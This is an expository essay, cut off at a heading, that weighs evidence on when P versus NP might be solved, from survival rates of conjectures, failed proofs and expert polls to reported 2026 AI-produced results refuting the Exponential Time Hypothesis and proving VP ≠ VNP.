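Opinions about methods may be better evidence of how far off a solution is than predicted dates are. In 2002 Gasarch counted 36 of 52 people who thought the right technique was already known and only the way to apply it was missing. In 2012, 65 people expected new techniques or hard mathematics, and only 5 thought the known techniques would be enough. The comparison is rough because he sorted free-text answers by hand and, in 2002, seems to have counted everyone who named an existing field among the 36. His own predicted date moved from 2100 to 2525. He took 2525 from a pop song, but he chose a remote date because he thought P versus NP was where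 Fermat's Last Theorem had been in the mid-1600s, when even the best mathematicians lacked the theory that the eventual proof would need.

### How long other conjectures lasted

In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used 18 solved problems to estimate in New Scientist that P versus NP had a roughly 50% chance of being solved by 2024. It was not solved by then, which is unsurprising for a single 50% forecast. But the estimate was flawed because it left out every problem that was still open, as a reader pointed out at the time.

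Counting only solved conjectures makes waiting times look too short. Suppose mathematicians posed ten conjectures in 1960, solved five after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, and never solved the others. In 2010 the median waiting time for the solved conjectures is 30 years, but the other five are still open after 50.

Hisano and Sornette tried to fix the method in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012). They took Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and dropped 16 that they couldn't date. That left 144, of which 60 had been settled by January 2012 and 84 were open.

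A second problem was that the number of new conjectures on the list grew by about 2% a year, so for every conjecture posed in 1912 there were about seven posed in 2012. Few conjectures on such a list are old enough to have lasted a century, whatever their real chances of doing so. Even if nobody ever solved anything, the number of open conjectures of a given age would fall by about 2% for each extra year of age. This growth therefore hides much of what we might learn from the data about how difficult mathematics is.

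To get around this, Hisano and Sornette simulated lists of conjectures that grew at 2% a year, gave each conjecture a random waiting time, and compared the results with the real list. The simplest good fit was an exponential distribution of waiting times, which means a constant hazard rate of 1% a year and a mean wait of 100 years. Three other families of distributions fitted about as well. The choice matters for old problems because under one of the three, the lognormal, the hazard rate eventually falls as a problem ages. The data aren't sufficient to determine whether it does.

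Their abstract says that the data are too few and the process too unstable for a meaningful conclusion. The paper nevertheless ends with a best guess of 41% for a solution by 2024, which they took as a sign that New Scientist's figure was of the right order of magnitude. They mention growth in the number of mathematicians but don't show their calculation. A constant rate of 1% a year from 1971 to 2024 gives the same figure, since 1 − e^(−0.53) is 0.41. If they calculated it that way, their forecast was too high, because by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those 53 years. At that rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve years was only about 11%.

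AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, made a similar estimate because open theoretical problems in AI might take about as long to solve as those in mathematics. Its researchers collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020) uses a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which divides the number of conjectures solved at each age by the number still open and under observation until then. Unsolved conjectures count only for the years they have been observed. The resulting curve fits an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, which means an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being solved each year.

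The two estimates aren't independent, because both use conjectures listed on Wikipedia. Conjectures that were resolved within a few years rarely become famous enough to be listed there, which lowers the estimated rate. Bergal also suspects that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would raise the estimated rate. P versus NP is also not a typical entry, since it is famous partly because so many attempts to solve it have failed, so its rate could be well below the average.

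The seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000 are a narrower comparison group, but no better. By mid-2026 only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had an accepted solution. The seven problems had been open for a combined total of about 159 years since they were listed, so one success again gives a rate of about 0.6% a year. But with only one success, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

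### What the rates imply

If the problem has a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, the chance that it stays open for ten more years is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

Another rule uses only the problem's age. In *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, a post written with Ken Regan, Lipton (2019) applies the Doomsday argument, usually used to estimate how long humanity will last. Suppose that today is a random moment in the problem's life. The share of that life already past is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The problem was 55 years old in 2026, so it will last at least t more years exactly when that share is at most 55/(55 + t), which has probability 55/(55 + t). For t = 10, this is 55/65, or about 85%, which leaves about a 15% chance of a solution within ten years.

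| Assumption in 2026 | Solved within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.6% a year | 6% | 26% | 45% |
| Constant 1% a year | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| Constant 2% a year | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| Age only, from 1971 | 15% | 48% | 65% |
| Age only, from Gödel's letter of 1956 | 12.5% | 42% | 59% |

The age rule implies a yearly hazard rate of one divided by the problem's age in years, which was 10% in 1981 and 1.8% in 2026. Because this rate keeps falling, the age rule must eventually conflict with a constant rate. Lipton and Regan calculate that for a problem 87 years old, the age rule gives a 75% chance of lasting at least 29 more years, while a constant 1% a year gives slightly less. The gap widens as the problem ages. The record of P versus NP alone is not enough to choose between the rules, because it covers only one problem, which is still unsolved.

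Paul Beame used a version of the age rule in the 2012 poll. The problem was 40 years old, so he would bet even money on a solution in the next 40. But the rule is reliable only if it is applied at a random moment in the problem's life. Regan learned of the problem in 1979, when it was eight years old, and the rule would have made him 75% confident of a solution by 2003. Lipton heard about it within months of Cook's paper, so the rule would have given him a far worse prediction.

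Every row of the table also measures time in years, as if the same amount of work will be done in 2030 as in 1980. The estimates change if they are based on effort instead. If effort has grown by 2% a year since 1971, as the number of new conjectures has, the next ten years would contain about a third as much work as the previous 55, and the age rule would give 25% instead of 15%. If machines suddenly multiply the work on the problem by ten, and each unit of work is as useful as before, ten years would contain as much work as a hundred years at the earlier rate, and the 1% row would give 63% instead of 10%.

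In July 2026, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). The people doing mathematics were changing too. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, took six months off in 2024 to do mathematics, partly because language models were becoming so capable. He later became one of the most active commenters on Thomas Bloom's website (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

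But if proving P ≠ NP depends more on a new idea than on the amount of work, ten times as many attempts might barely change the chance of a solution in any given year. The Jacobian conjecture shows that AI can change that chance for an old problem, but not that it has done so for P versus NP.

Prediction markets add little. In a copy from 23 February 2026, Manifold's *Which Millenium Problems will be among the last 3 to be solved?* gave P versus NP a 67% chance of being among the last three Clay problems to be solved, compared with 64% for the Hodge conjecture and 58% for the Riemann hypothesis. Related markets gave a 40% chance that at least one more Clay problem would be solved before 2030 and a 4% chance that all of them would be solved by 2030. If those prices are consistent, the chance that P versus NP will be solved by 2030 is between 4% and 40%. Even the lower figure may be too high,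 because the traders use play money and few people will tie it up for years to correct a price of 4%.

### What failed proofs reveal

The best-known serious claim to have solved the problem is Vinay Deolalikar's, from August 2010. His paper of more than 100 pages argued that P ≠ NP. Lipton, who put aside his other work to read it, told Geoff Brumfiel for the article *Million-dollar problem cracked?* that he had not seen its approach before.

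The paper starts from a theorem of Moshe Vardi and Neil Immerman that describes P without mentioning machines or time. On structures whose elements come in a fixed order, a property is in P exactly when a formula can express it using ordinary logic plus an operator that applies a definition repeatedly until the result stops changing. Deolalikar wanted to show that no such formula can capture how the solutions of random k-SAT formulas (SAT with k literals per clause) are distributed among all assignments.

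Within a week, readers had found two serious faults. Immerman pointed out that the paper misused his theorem. The class it actually studied was much weaker than P, as Lipton (2010) explains in *The P≠NP Proof Is One Week Old*. The other fault was in the plan. In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, Aaronson credits Ryan Williams with the objection that the shape of the solution space alone can't separate k-SAT from much easier problems. For example, systems of linear equations modulo 2 can also have solutions in widely separated clusters, yet the elimination method taught in schools solves them quickly.

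Fields medalists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers took part in the online discussion of Deolalikar's claim. Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* presents the discussion as a new model for checking research. A year later, Lipton (2011), in *Deolalikar's Claim One Year Later*, saw no compelling sign of a proof, though he thought Deolalikar's paper might still yield smaller results.

The failed claim gave forecasters almost no reason to move their predicted date in either direction. It failed because it replaced P with a weaker class, and people already knew how to prove lower bounds for weaker classes. A failure caused by a gap in one lemma near the end would have been more encouraging.

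Most other claims are even less informative. Gerhard Woeginger kept a public list of claimed proofs, which had 43 entries when Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, mentioned it on his blog in November 2008, and 116 at its last update in September 2016. The list grew by about nine entries a year between those dates. An encyclopedia article, *P versus NP*, gives the split as 61 proofs that P = NP, 49 that P ≠ NP, and 6 of other results, such as undecidability. At least 49 must be wrong, since P = NP and P ≠ NP can't both be true. The number of claims would help estimate how close a solution is only if people made more of them when a solution was near, and nothing suggests that they do.

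Experts also write failed proofs, but they usually find the mistake before anyone else sees it. Ron Fagin told Gasarch in 2002 that he had proved at least twice that some problems in NP have no short certificates for their "no" answers, which would imply P ≠ NP. He had also proved at least twice that all problems in NP do have them. None of his proofs held up for more than about three days. Béla Bollobás and Charles Read celebrated their proof over dinner before they found the fatal error in it.

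A failed attempt can be valuable if someone works out why it had to fail. Woeginger noted that only one paper on his list had passed peer review and won general acceptance, and that was Mihalis Yannakakis's proof that a certain approach to the question can never work. Such results are rare, partly because few experts still read the claims. In Computational Complexity's *Debunking Proofs* (2009), Gasarch wrote that anyone claiming to have proved P ≠ NP should begin the paper by explaining how the proof gets around the known barriers, and that refuting such papers wasn't worth most researchers' time.

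### Fortnow's forecast of June 2026

On 10 June 2026, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* that he did not expect a proof in his lifetime, whether from people, machines or both working together. This was a much firmer prediction than he had made in the polls.

He had just seen an AI disprove a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. He was impressed, but thought that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress, and that the Clay problems were much harder than Erdős's combinatorial ones.

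Fortnow's main argument is that a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every fast algorithm, including ones that make no sense to us. A fast algorithm for finding cliques need not search for cliques at all. Gasarch had given him the example of an algorithm that writes the network as a table of zeros and ones, computes the table's eigenvalues (a standard list of numbers), and answers "yes" if two entries at prime positions in the list differ by more than 1/k. This algorithm doesn't work, but a proof has to rule it out along with every other strange procedure. According to Fortnow, the only general way we know to handle arbitrary polynomial-time algorithms is to simulate them, and the oracle results show that simulation isn't enough. Other approaches have stalled on much weaker models of computation. He suggested first trying something easier, such as showing that SAT has no quadratic-time algorithm,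 and predicted that this would fail too.

One commenter answered that the number of possible algorithms can't be the obstacle, because Turing's simple proof about the halting problem excludes every algorithm, however slow or strange. Another replied that Turing's result is easier to prove precisely because it involves no time limit. The reply is right that the time limit matters, since it is why diagonalization failed. But it attributes the difficulty to the time limit instead of the variety of algorithms, which is a different argument from the one with the eigenvalues.

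A third reader cited decision trees, which count only the input bits an algorithm reads, and communication complexity, which counts only the bits that two parties exchange. In both models, researchers have proved lower bounds that apply to every algorithm. But neither model counts computation steps, and P versus NP is about how many of those steps a problem requires.

The most interesting objection was that the shortest proof may combine ideas from three or four distant areas of mathematics, and that an AI system might be an expert in all of them when perhaps no human is. Nobody could test this in June 2026, but if it is true, the failures of human specialists are weaker evidence than they seem. Another commenter thought that the field had too few results and too little structure for an AI's proof search to learn from, and that AI might do better at designing algorithms, which would help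 only if P = NP.

Fortnow also advised against trying the problem in Lean. He couldn't get an AI to write a complete Lean proof even of the fact that P stays the same when "yes" and "no" answers are swapped. Commenters replied that complexity theory just hadn't been formalized yet, and one outlined how to define P by evaluating circuits. By November, Yianni and Allahyar had a Lean proof of their circuit bound for 3-SAT. Circuits are easier to formalize than running times, so their proof doesn't fully answer Fortnow, but the obstacle was smaller than he had suggested.

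He gave no probability. If "my lifetime" means about 30 more years, a constant rate of 1% a year gives a 26% chance of a solution and the age rule gives 35%, so he must think that P versus NP is considerably harder than an average old conjecture. He has good reasons to think so, but it is less clear how he can rule out a new approach for three decades. In 2002 he also believed that no known technique came close, and he concluded then that it was impossible to tell whether a solution would take 5 years or 500.

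## October 2026: AI systems announce a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

*Large Language Model for Science* described an early attempt, in 2023, to use a language model on P versus NP. Qingxiu Dong and colleagues led GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, through 97 turns of dialogue, having it break the question into parts and criticize its own answers. The result was an outline of a proof that P ≠ NP. The outline did not prove the claim, and no proof checker verified it. It is not independent evidence for P ≠ NP either, because the researchers chose the questions and steered the model towards a conclusion that two of them had already reached in an earlier paper.

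### The release of 6 October

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by its models (Enter.co). In *The Mathocalypse*, written the next day, Aaronson (2026) counted 372 major results and listed several that would each have been a candidate for result of the year. One is a way to multiply two n×n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps, down from about n^2.37. Another shows that random numbers add no power to algorithms with logarithmic memory. Only some of the results came with Lean proofs.

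Complexity theorists most discussed the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. A unique game is a list of constraints on variables that each take one of k values. Each constraint joins two variables, and for each value of either one it allows exactly one value of the other, as in x − y = 3 modulo 10. If all the constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find. We try each of the k values for one variable, and the constraints force the values of all the variables linked to it.

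According to the conjecture, this stops working as soon as a few constraints must fail. Its precise claim is that for every ε > 0, there is some k for which it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish games where some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints from games where no assignment satisfies more than ε of them. With ε = 0.01, an algorithm would only have to distinguish games where at least 99% of the constraints can be satisfied together from games where at most 1% can.

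The conjecture matters because it sets the limits of approximation for many other problems. In Max Cut, for example, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better percentage unless P = NP. Because of that condition, a proof of the conjecture doesn't bring P versus NP any closer to being settled. It ties more problems to the NP-complete ones without showing how hard any of them are.

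The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had yet understood it, or almost any of the other proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, sent him her first impressions. She found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI. It cites earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results don't rule out using it that way. She asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra what the paper's central device achieves, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. The construction rests on a recursive code unlike the standard ones in the field, which she called "some alien craziness". She also noticed separate proofs for Max Cut and other applications that don't use the conjecture.

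### The hypothesis and the claim

Twenty days later OpenAI announced a result much closer to P versus NP. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) steps. Schöning's bound of (4/3)^n can be written as 2^(0.415n). Better algorithms can lower the constant 0.415, but if ETH is true, they cannot lower it past some limit above zero.

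Hundreds of papers use ETH to show that some other problem has no fast algorithm. Williams, quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, explains a stronger version, Strong ETH, as the claim that when clauses have enough literals, no algorithm can run much faster than 2^n, not even in 1.9999^n. He had publicly doubted Strong ETH for years, because other NP-complete problems had algorithms faster than exhaustive search and he saw no reason why SAT should be different.

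OpenAI's paper, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, names only the company as its author. Its algorithm takes a formula with n variables, m clauses and at most k literals per clause, for any fixed k, and counts the satisfying assignments exactly. It uses no random numbers and only a polynomial amount of memory. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, give the running time as a polynomial in n + m multiplied by

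2^(C n log log n / √log n)

where the logarithms are natural and C is a constant that depends on k. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the log log n disappears. The exponent is n multiplied by C log log n/√log n, and that factor shrinks towards zero as n grows. It therefore falls below every fixed ε, which contradicts ETH. Since the same holds for every fixed k, it contradicts Strong ETH too.

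OpenAI said that its model found the refutation on 16 October and that a Lean version was ready a day later, according to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026). The company announced it on 26 October. Within hours, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, with "Claude (Anthropic)" as the author and Lean files attached. Anthropic said that an internal research model had found the core algorithm without human input, also on 16 October, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*. The running time of Anthropic's algorithm has the same form as OpenAI's.

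### How the algorithm works

The main body of OpenAI's paper develops a method that Dias and Lima explain with the formula (a or b) and (b or c), which is small enough to check by hand. As in arithmetization, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, so each clause has the value 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the values of the two clauses and adding up the products over all eight assignments gives the number of satisfying assignments, which is 5.

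If the clauses had no variable in common, we could count for each one separately and multiply the results. With 100 variables in two separate groups of 50, this would take 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. Here the clauses share b, so we keep the first one the same and gradually rewrite the second, replacing each b with (1 − T)b + Tc, where T is a number we can choose.

- If c is 1, the second clause has the value 1 whatever T is. Three of the four choices of a and b satisfy the first clause, which contributes 3 to the total.
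- If c is 0, the second clause has the value (1 − T)b, so only assignments with b = 1 count. Both values of a then satisfy the first clause, which contributes 2(1 − T).

The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 0 we have the original formula. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "c or c", and the formula splits into a part with a and b, which has three good assignments, and a part with c, which has one. The total is therefore 3 × 1 = 3. Since the total is linear in T, we can use its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 to calculate that it is 5 at T = 0.

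For a real formula, the total is a polynomial of high degree in T. The algorithm computes the polynomial's value and many of its derivatives at a few points, and from these it recovers the value at T = 0. In a hard formula, no choice of T separates the variables completely. The algorithm allows a clause to depend on variables outside its group, but only through a few sums, such as how many variables in another group are true. It goes through every combination of values for these sums, and for each combination it counts the groups separately.

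This creates three sources of work, and reducing one can increase another. The work inside a group doubles with every variable added to it. Smaller groups require more sums, and therefore more combinations. With fewer points, the algorithm needs more derivatives at each, and the work of computing them grows quickly because a formula that splits exactly at T = 1 no longer splits at T = 1.001. OpenAI's paper balances the three by using about √log n/(log log n)^2 groups. Each group's share of the variables slowly shrinks as n grows, so the algorithm doesn't have to search exhaustively over any fixed fraction of them.

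An appendix proves the announcement's slightly better bound by a different method that combines small tables of numbers along a network. Anthropic's algorithm also works recursively. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), each level of the recursion squares the number of nodes and lowers the exponent by a constant factor. Squaring a number only doubles its logarithm, which helps explain why such a large increase in size brings a small gain.

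Dias and Lima also prove that one form of the interpolation method can't run in polynomial time. In the example, the second clause contains b with the weight 1 − T, which is 1 at T = 0 and 0 only at T = 1. In general, each such weight is a polynomial that equals 1 at T = 0, so it can be zero at only a few points, and a formula with many links can't split well at every point the algorithm needs. On typical random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable, this form of the method takes at least 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c > 0. Their argument doesn't cover the appendix's method, whose limits are unknown.

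### Between 2^n and a polynomial

A running time is subexponential if its exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n. Such running times can differ enormously. The table shows the number of steps, with the hidden constant C set to 1.

| Running time | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^3 (polynomial) | 10^6 | 10^12 | 10^18 |
| 2^√n (subexponential) | 10^3 | 10^30 | 10^301 |
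| 2^(n log log n/√log n) (the new bound) | 10^21 | 10^2,202 | 10^212,660 |
| (4/3)^n (Schöning, 1999) | 10^12 | 10^1,249 | 10^124,939 |
| 2^n (exhaustive search) | 10^30 | 10^3,010 | 10^301,030 |

Even with this generous constant, the new bound is better than Schöning's only for formulas with more than about 10^62 variables. OpenAI's paper doesn't state the constant. Dias and Lima calculate that if C is 2, the bound beats exhaustive search only beyond 10^32 variables, and if C is 3, only beyond 10^126, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They then trace the constants through the proof in the appendix and find that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the running time the proof guarantees is worse than exhaustive search unless n + m has more than a billion binary digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*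 finds, under a simplified model of running time, that algorithms of Anthropic's type give no speedup for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

These figures describe what the proofs guarantee, and an actual run might be faster. They still mean that neither algorithm is practical in its present form. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports that OpenAI said practical improvements would need "significant further research".

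### What a Lean check establishes

Lean checks every step of a formal proof. If it accepts a file, and the checker itself works correctly, the theorem stated in the file follows from the definitions and axioms used. This rules out the gaps in reasoning that ended most earlier claims about P versus NP.

But Lean can't check that the theorem in the file matches the paper's claim. For example, a valid Lean proof about the weaker class that Deolalikar studied in 2010 would not have proved anything about P.

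A refutation of ETH has to define running time using a model of a computer, and small changes to the model can make the theorem worthless. For example, suppose the definition allowed a different program for each n. There are only finitely many 3-SAT formulas with n variables and no repeated clauses, so each program could contain a list of all the answers and look them up. A machine that could multiply and divide numbers of any length in a single step could also solve SAT in polynomially many steps. Both results would be true, but neither would contradict ETH. An expert therefore has to read the definitions and the final theorem, which is far less work than reading the proof.

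Root.cz reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one still strong enough to refute ETH. The exact exponent in the announcement therefore relies on the written proof.

Stefan Szeider of TU Wien expected the proof to survive review, but said that humans must compare the formal statement with the paper's claim, according to Tamindir. Anthropic gave the same warning about a later result. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company's documentation, which says that a Lean check doesn't establish that the formal statements capture everything in the paper. Two competing companies produced separate Lean versions, which makes a mistake in the definitions less likely to matter because both versions would have to contain one.

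Because these Lean proofs concern running times, they answer Fortnow's doubts about Lean more fully than the circuit bound for 3-SAT did.

### The review

Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to lead an independent review with Williams. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they are unpaid and signed no confidentiality agreement. In an open letter, they asked OpenAI to release all the raw data and pay for a conference, and the company agreed to both. They also wrote that nobody should treat their participation as a certification of the result, and proposed an online meeting before the end of 2026. The day before the announcement, AGMAI, a panel of mathematicians that advises AI companies on such releases, had recommended that companies not choose in advance who receives their results first.

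The experts in charge of the review had apparently published no verdict by early December 2026, although the refutation had been machine-checked. Other researchers were already using the result widely, with varying degrees of confidence. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats ETH as refuted. Dias and Lima assume that OpenAI's proofs are correct but don't assess them, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) still refers to the algorithms as "reported".

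In an interview with AFP, published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret*, Paturi said that his first reaction was surprise, and Williams said he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof. He considers such thinking often more valuable than the solution. An account of how someone found the algorithm might also have helped people estimate how far away a proof of P ≠ NP is, by showing whether the same ideas could go further.

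### What follows for other hardness results

NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* repeats an estimate by Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look. Brunner and colleagues are more optimistic and propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) steps for any ε > 0. They prove that this is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with n variables. The new algorithms don't contradict the hypothesis, because √log n grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

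Most consequences of ETH survive this change with slightly smaller exponents. For example, one reduction turns a formula of size s into a network of about s^2 points, drawn without crossing links, that has a round trip visiting each point once if and only if the formula is satisfiable. ETH therefore implied that no algorithm finds such trips in networks of n points in 2^(o(√n)) steps. The older hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.49) steps, or any other fixed exponent of n below one half.

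Some of the finer lower bounds that followed from ETH don't follow from the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Suppose k^2 people stand in k rows of k, and we want to choose one person from each row so that all k are friends with each other. Trying every choice takes k^k steps, or 2^(k log k), and ETH implied that no algorithm could do substantially better. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is too coarse to distinguish exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor, so under it even a 2^k algorithm might exist. Szeider has proposed adopting the old bound for this problem as a separate hypothesis.

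The new algorithms don't automatically carry over to every NP-complete problem either. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that problems whose solutions must be connected networks are an exception. The natural way to express connectedness for n points needs about n log n variables. Putting that number into the new bound gives an exponent larger than n, so translating the problem this way gains nothing.

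### What follows for P versus NP

The algorithm doesn't run in polynomial time, so P versus NP stays open. According to Tamindir, Leslie Goldberg of Oxford said that the result has no direct effect on the question and that people shouldn't count it as progress towards an answer. Stearns and Hunt's power index offers a way to make this precise. A problem's power index is the greatest lower bound of all exponents α for which some algorithm solves it in O(2^(L^α)) steps. P = NP would make the index of SAT 0. Exhaustive search shows only that the index is at most 1, and this is still the best known upper bound after October 2026.

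Williams's method of proving lower bounds needs a small speed-up for general circuits, which the new algorithm does not provide. Turning a circuit into a 3-SAT formula requires an extra variable for each gate, so a circuit with n inputs and n^5 gates becomes a formula with more than n^5 variables, and the new algorithm then takes far more than 2^n steps. The method works for circuits whose size is a fixed multiple of n, because the number of variables in the formula is then also a fixed multiple of n. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) derives lower bounds from the new algorithms, but bounds for circuits of roughly linear size are much weaker than the superpolynomial bounds needed for P ≠ NP.

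The new algorithm also leaves the natural proofs barrier in place. The barrier assumes that some pseudorandom generator with k-bit seeds withstands all circuits of size below 2^(k^δ), for some δ > 0. An attacker could use the new algorithm to search for a matching seed, but the generator's circuit has at least about k gates, so the search means solving a 3-SAT formula with at least about k variables. That takes at least 2^(k log log k/√log k) steps, which exceeds 2^(k^δ) for every δ below 1 once k is large enough. With k = 1,000,000 and δ = 1/3, the barrier assumes that attacks take more than 2^100 steps, and this one takes about 2^706,000 if the algorithm's hidden constant is 1. If the generator's circuit has k^2 gates, the attack is slower than trying every seed.

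To refute the assumption this way, someone would need to solve 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(n^ε) steps for every ε > 0, so an algorithm that took 2^(n^0.9) steps would not be enough. The result does rule out the strongest version of the assumption, in which a generator with linear-size circuits withstands attacks of 2^(εk) steps for some fixed ε > 0. As far as OpenAI and the reviewers can tell, the result does not affect encryption in current use, though Impagliazzo told AFP that future extensions might make stronger encryption necessary.

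The result mainly changes how much trust a widely held belief about hardness deserves. People believed ETH largely because decades of work on 3-SAT had only lowered the constant in the exponent, and the case for P ≠ NP rests partly on the same failure to find much faster algorithms. According to a summary credited to Claude in Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough*, Williams advised computer scientists to give more weight to the possibility that P = NP, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that P still probably does not equal NP. Both statements are second-hand, so their exact wording is uncertain.

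The advice follows from elementary probability. If P = NP, then ETH is false, so any probability someone gives to P = NP is part of the probability they give to ETH being false. Suppose that in September 2026 they gave 2% to P = NP and 10% to ETH being false. If they learn only that ETH is false, their probability that P = NP becomes 2/10, or 20%. But they have also learned that the algorithm saves very little time, which is consistent with SAT requiring almost exponential time. This should lower the figure, by an amount that depends on how likely they think it is that such a weak algorithm would be found first if a polynomial one existed.

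The refutation is weaker evidence about how soon anyone will prove P ≠ NP. ETH was the claim that no algorithm of a certain speed exists, so a single algorithm was enough to disprove it. Proving P ≠ NP requires showing that no fast algorithm exists, and neither company's October paper on ETH proves a result of that kind for general computation.

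## November 2026: the algebraic version of the problem and the change in expert estimates

Four weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI announced the refutation of ETH, both companies published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a lower bound that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. Anthropic released its proof on 23 November 2026. OpenAI released its own about six hours later, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. VP and VNP are the counterparts of P and NP for computations that add and multiply numbers instead of handling bits. Theorists had regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, and Basu and Sabin write that many had considered it well out of reach.

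### Arithmetic circuits and the permanent

An arithmetic circuit is a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. Its inputs are variables and constants, its output is a polynomial, and its size is its number of gates. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent ad + bc needs three gates, two to multiply and one to add. The determinant ad − bc needs a fourth gate, which multiplies bc by −1.

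For larger matrices, the permanent is harder to compute than the determinant. The permanent of an n×n matrix is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row, with no two in the same column. The determinant uses the same products but gives half of them a minus sign. A 13×13 matrix has more than six billion of these products, as NDTV points out, yet Gaussian elimination finds its determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. Elimination works because subtracting one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, but this can change the permanent. For example, a 2×2 matrix whose entries are all 1 has determinant 0 and permanent 2. Subtracting the first row from the second gives the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), which leaves the determinant at 0 but changes the permanent to 0.

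Changing the sign of b turns the 2×2 determinant, ad − bc, into the permanent, ad + bc, and mathematicians once asked whether some choice of sign changes would do the same for larger matrices. *valiants permanent contributions* (2011), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, reports that Gábor Szegő proved that none does. In the 3×3 case, the determinant has three products with a plus sign and three with a minus sign, and each group of three uses each of the nine entries once. To make every product positive, the signs applied to the entries must multiply to 1 within each plus product, so all nine multiply to 1. But they must multiply to −1 within each minus product, so all nine would also have to multiply to −1, which is impossible.

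VP consists of families of polynomials, one for each n, whose degree and circuit size are both at most a fixed power of n. The limit on degree excludes polynomials such as x^(2^n), which a circuit can compute by squaring n times. A family is in VNP if we can get it by taking a VP family with extra variables and summing over all ways of setting those variables to 0 or 1. The extra variables correspond to the certificate in NP, but the sum combines the contributions of all certificates, while NP only requires that at least one of them works.

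The 2×2 permanent is the sum, over all zero-one values of e and f, of

(1 − 2e)(1 − 2f)(ae + bf)(ce + df)

When e = f = 0, this is 0. When only e is 1, it is −ac, and when only f is 1, it is −bd. When both are 1, it is (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd. The four values add up to ad + bc. A similar formula with one extra variable per column works for every n, which puts the permanent in VNP. It also gives a method for computing the permanent in roughly 2^n steps, and nobody knows a much faster one.

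If every entry is 0 or 1, the permanent counts matchings. If the rows are workers and the columns are jobs, with a 1 where a worker can do a job, the permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job. Valiant proved in 1979 that computing it is #P-complete, as Aaronson recalls in *Avi Wigderson’s “Permanent” Impact on Me*, which means it is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of an arbitrary formula. Valiant also showed that every family in VNP can be written as permanents of matrices that are not much larger, with variables and constants as entries. His conjecture is therefore that the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits.

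The construction doesn't work over fields of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In these fields plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

### The two proofs

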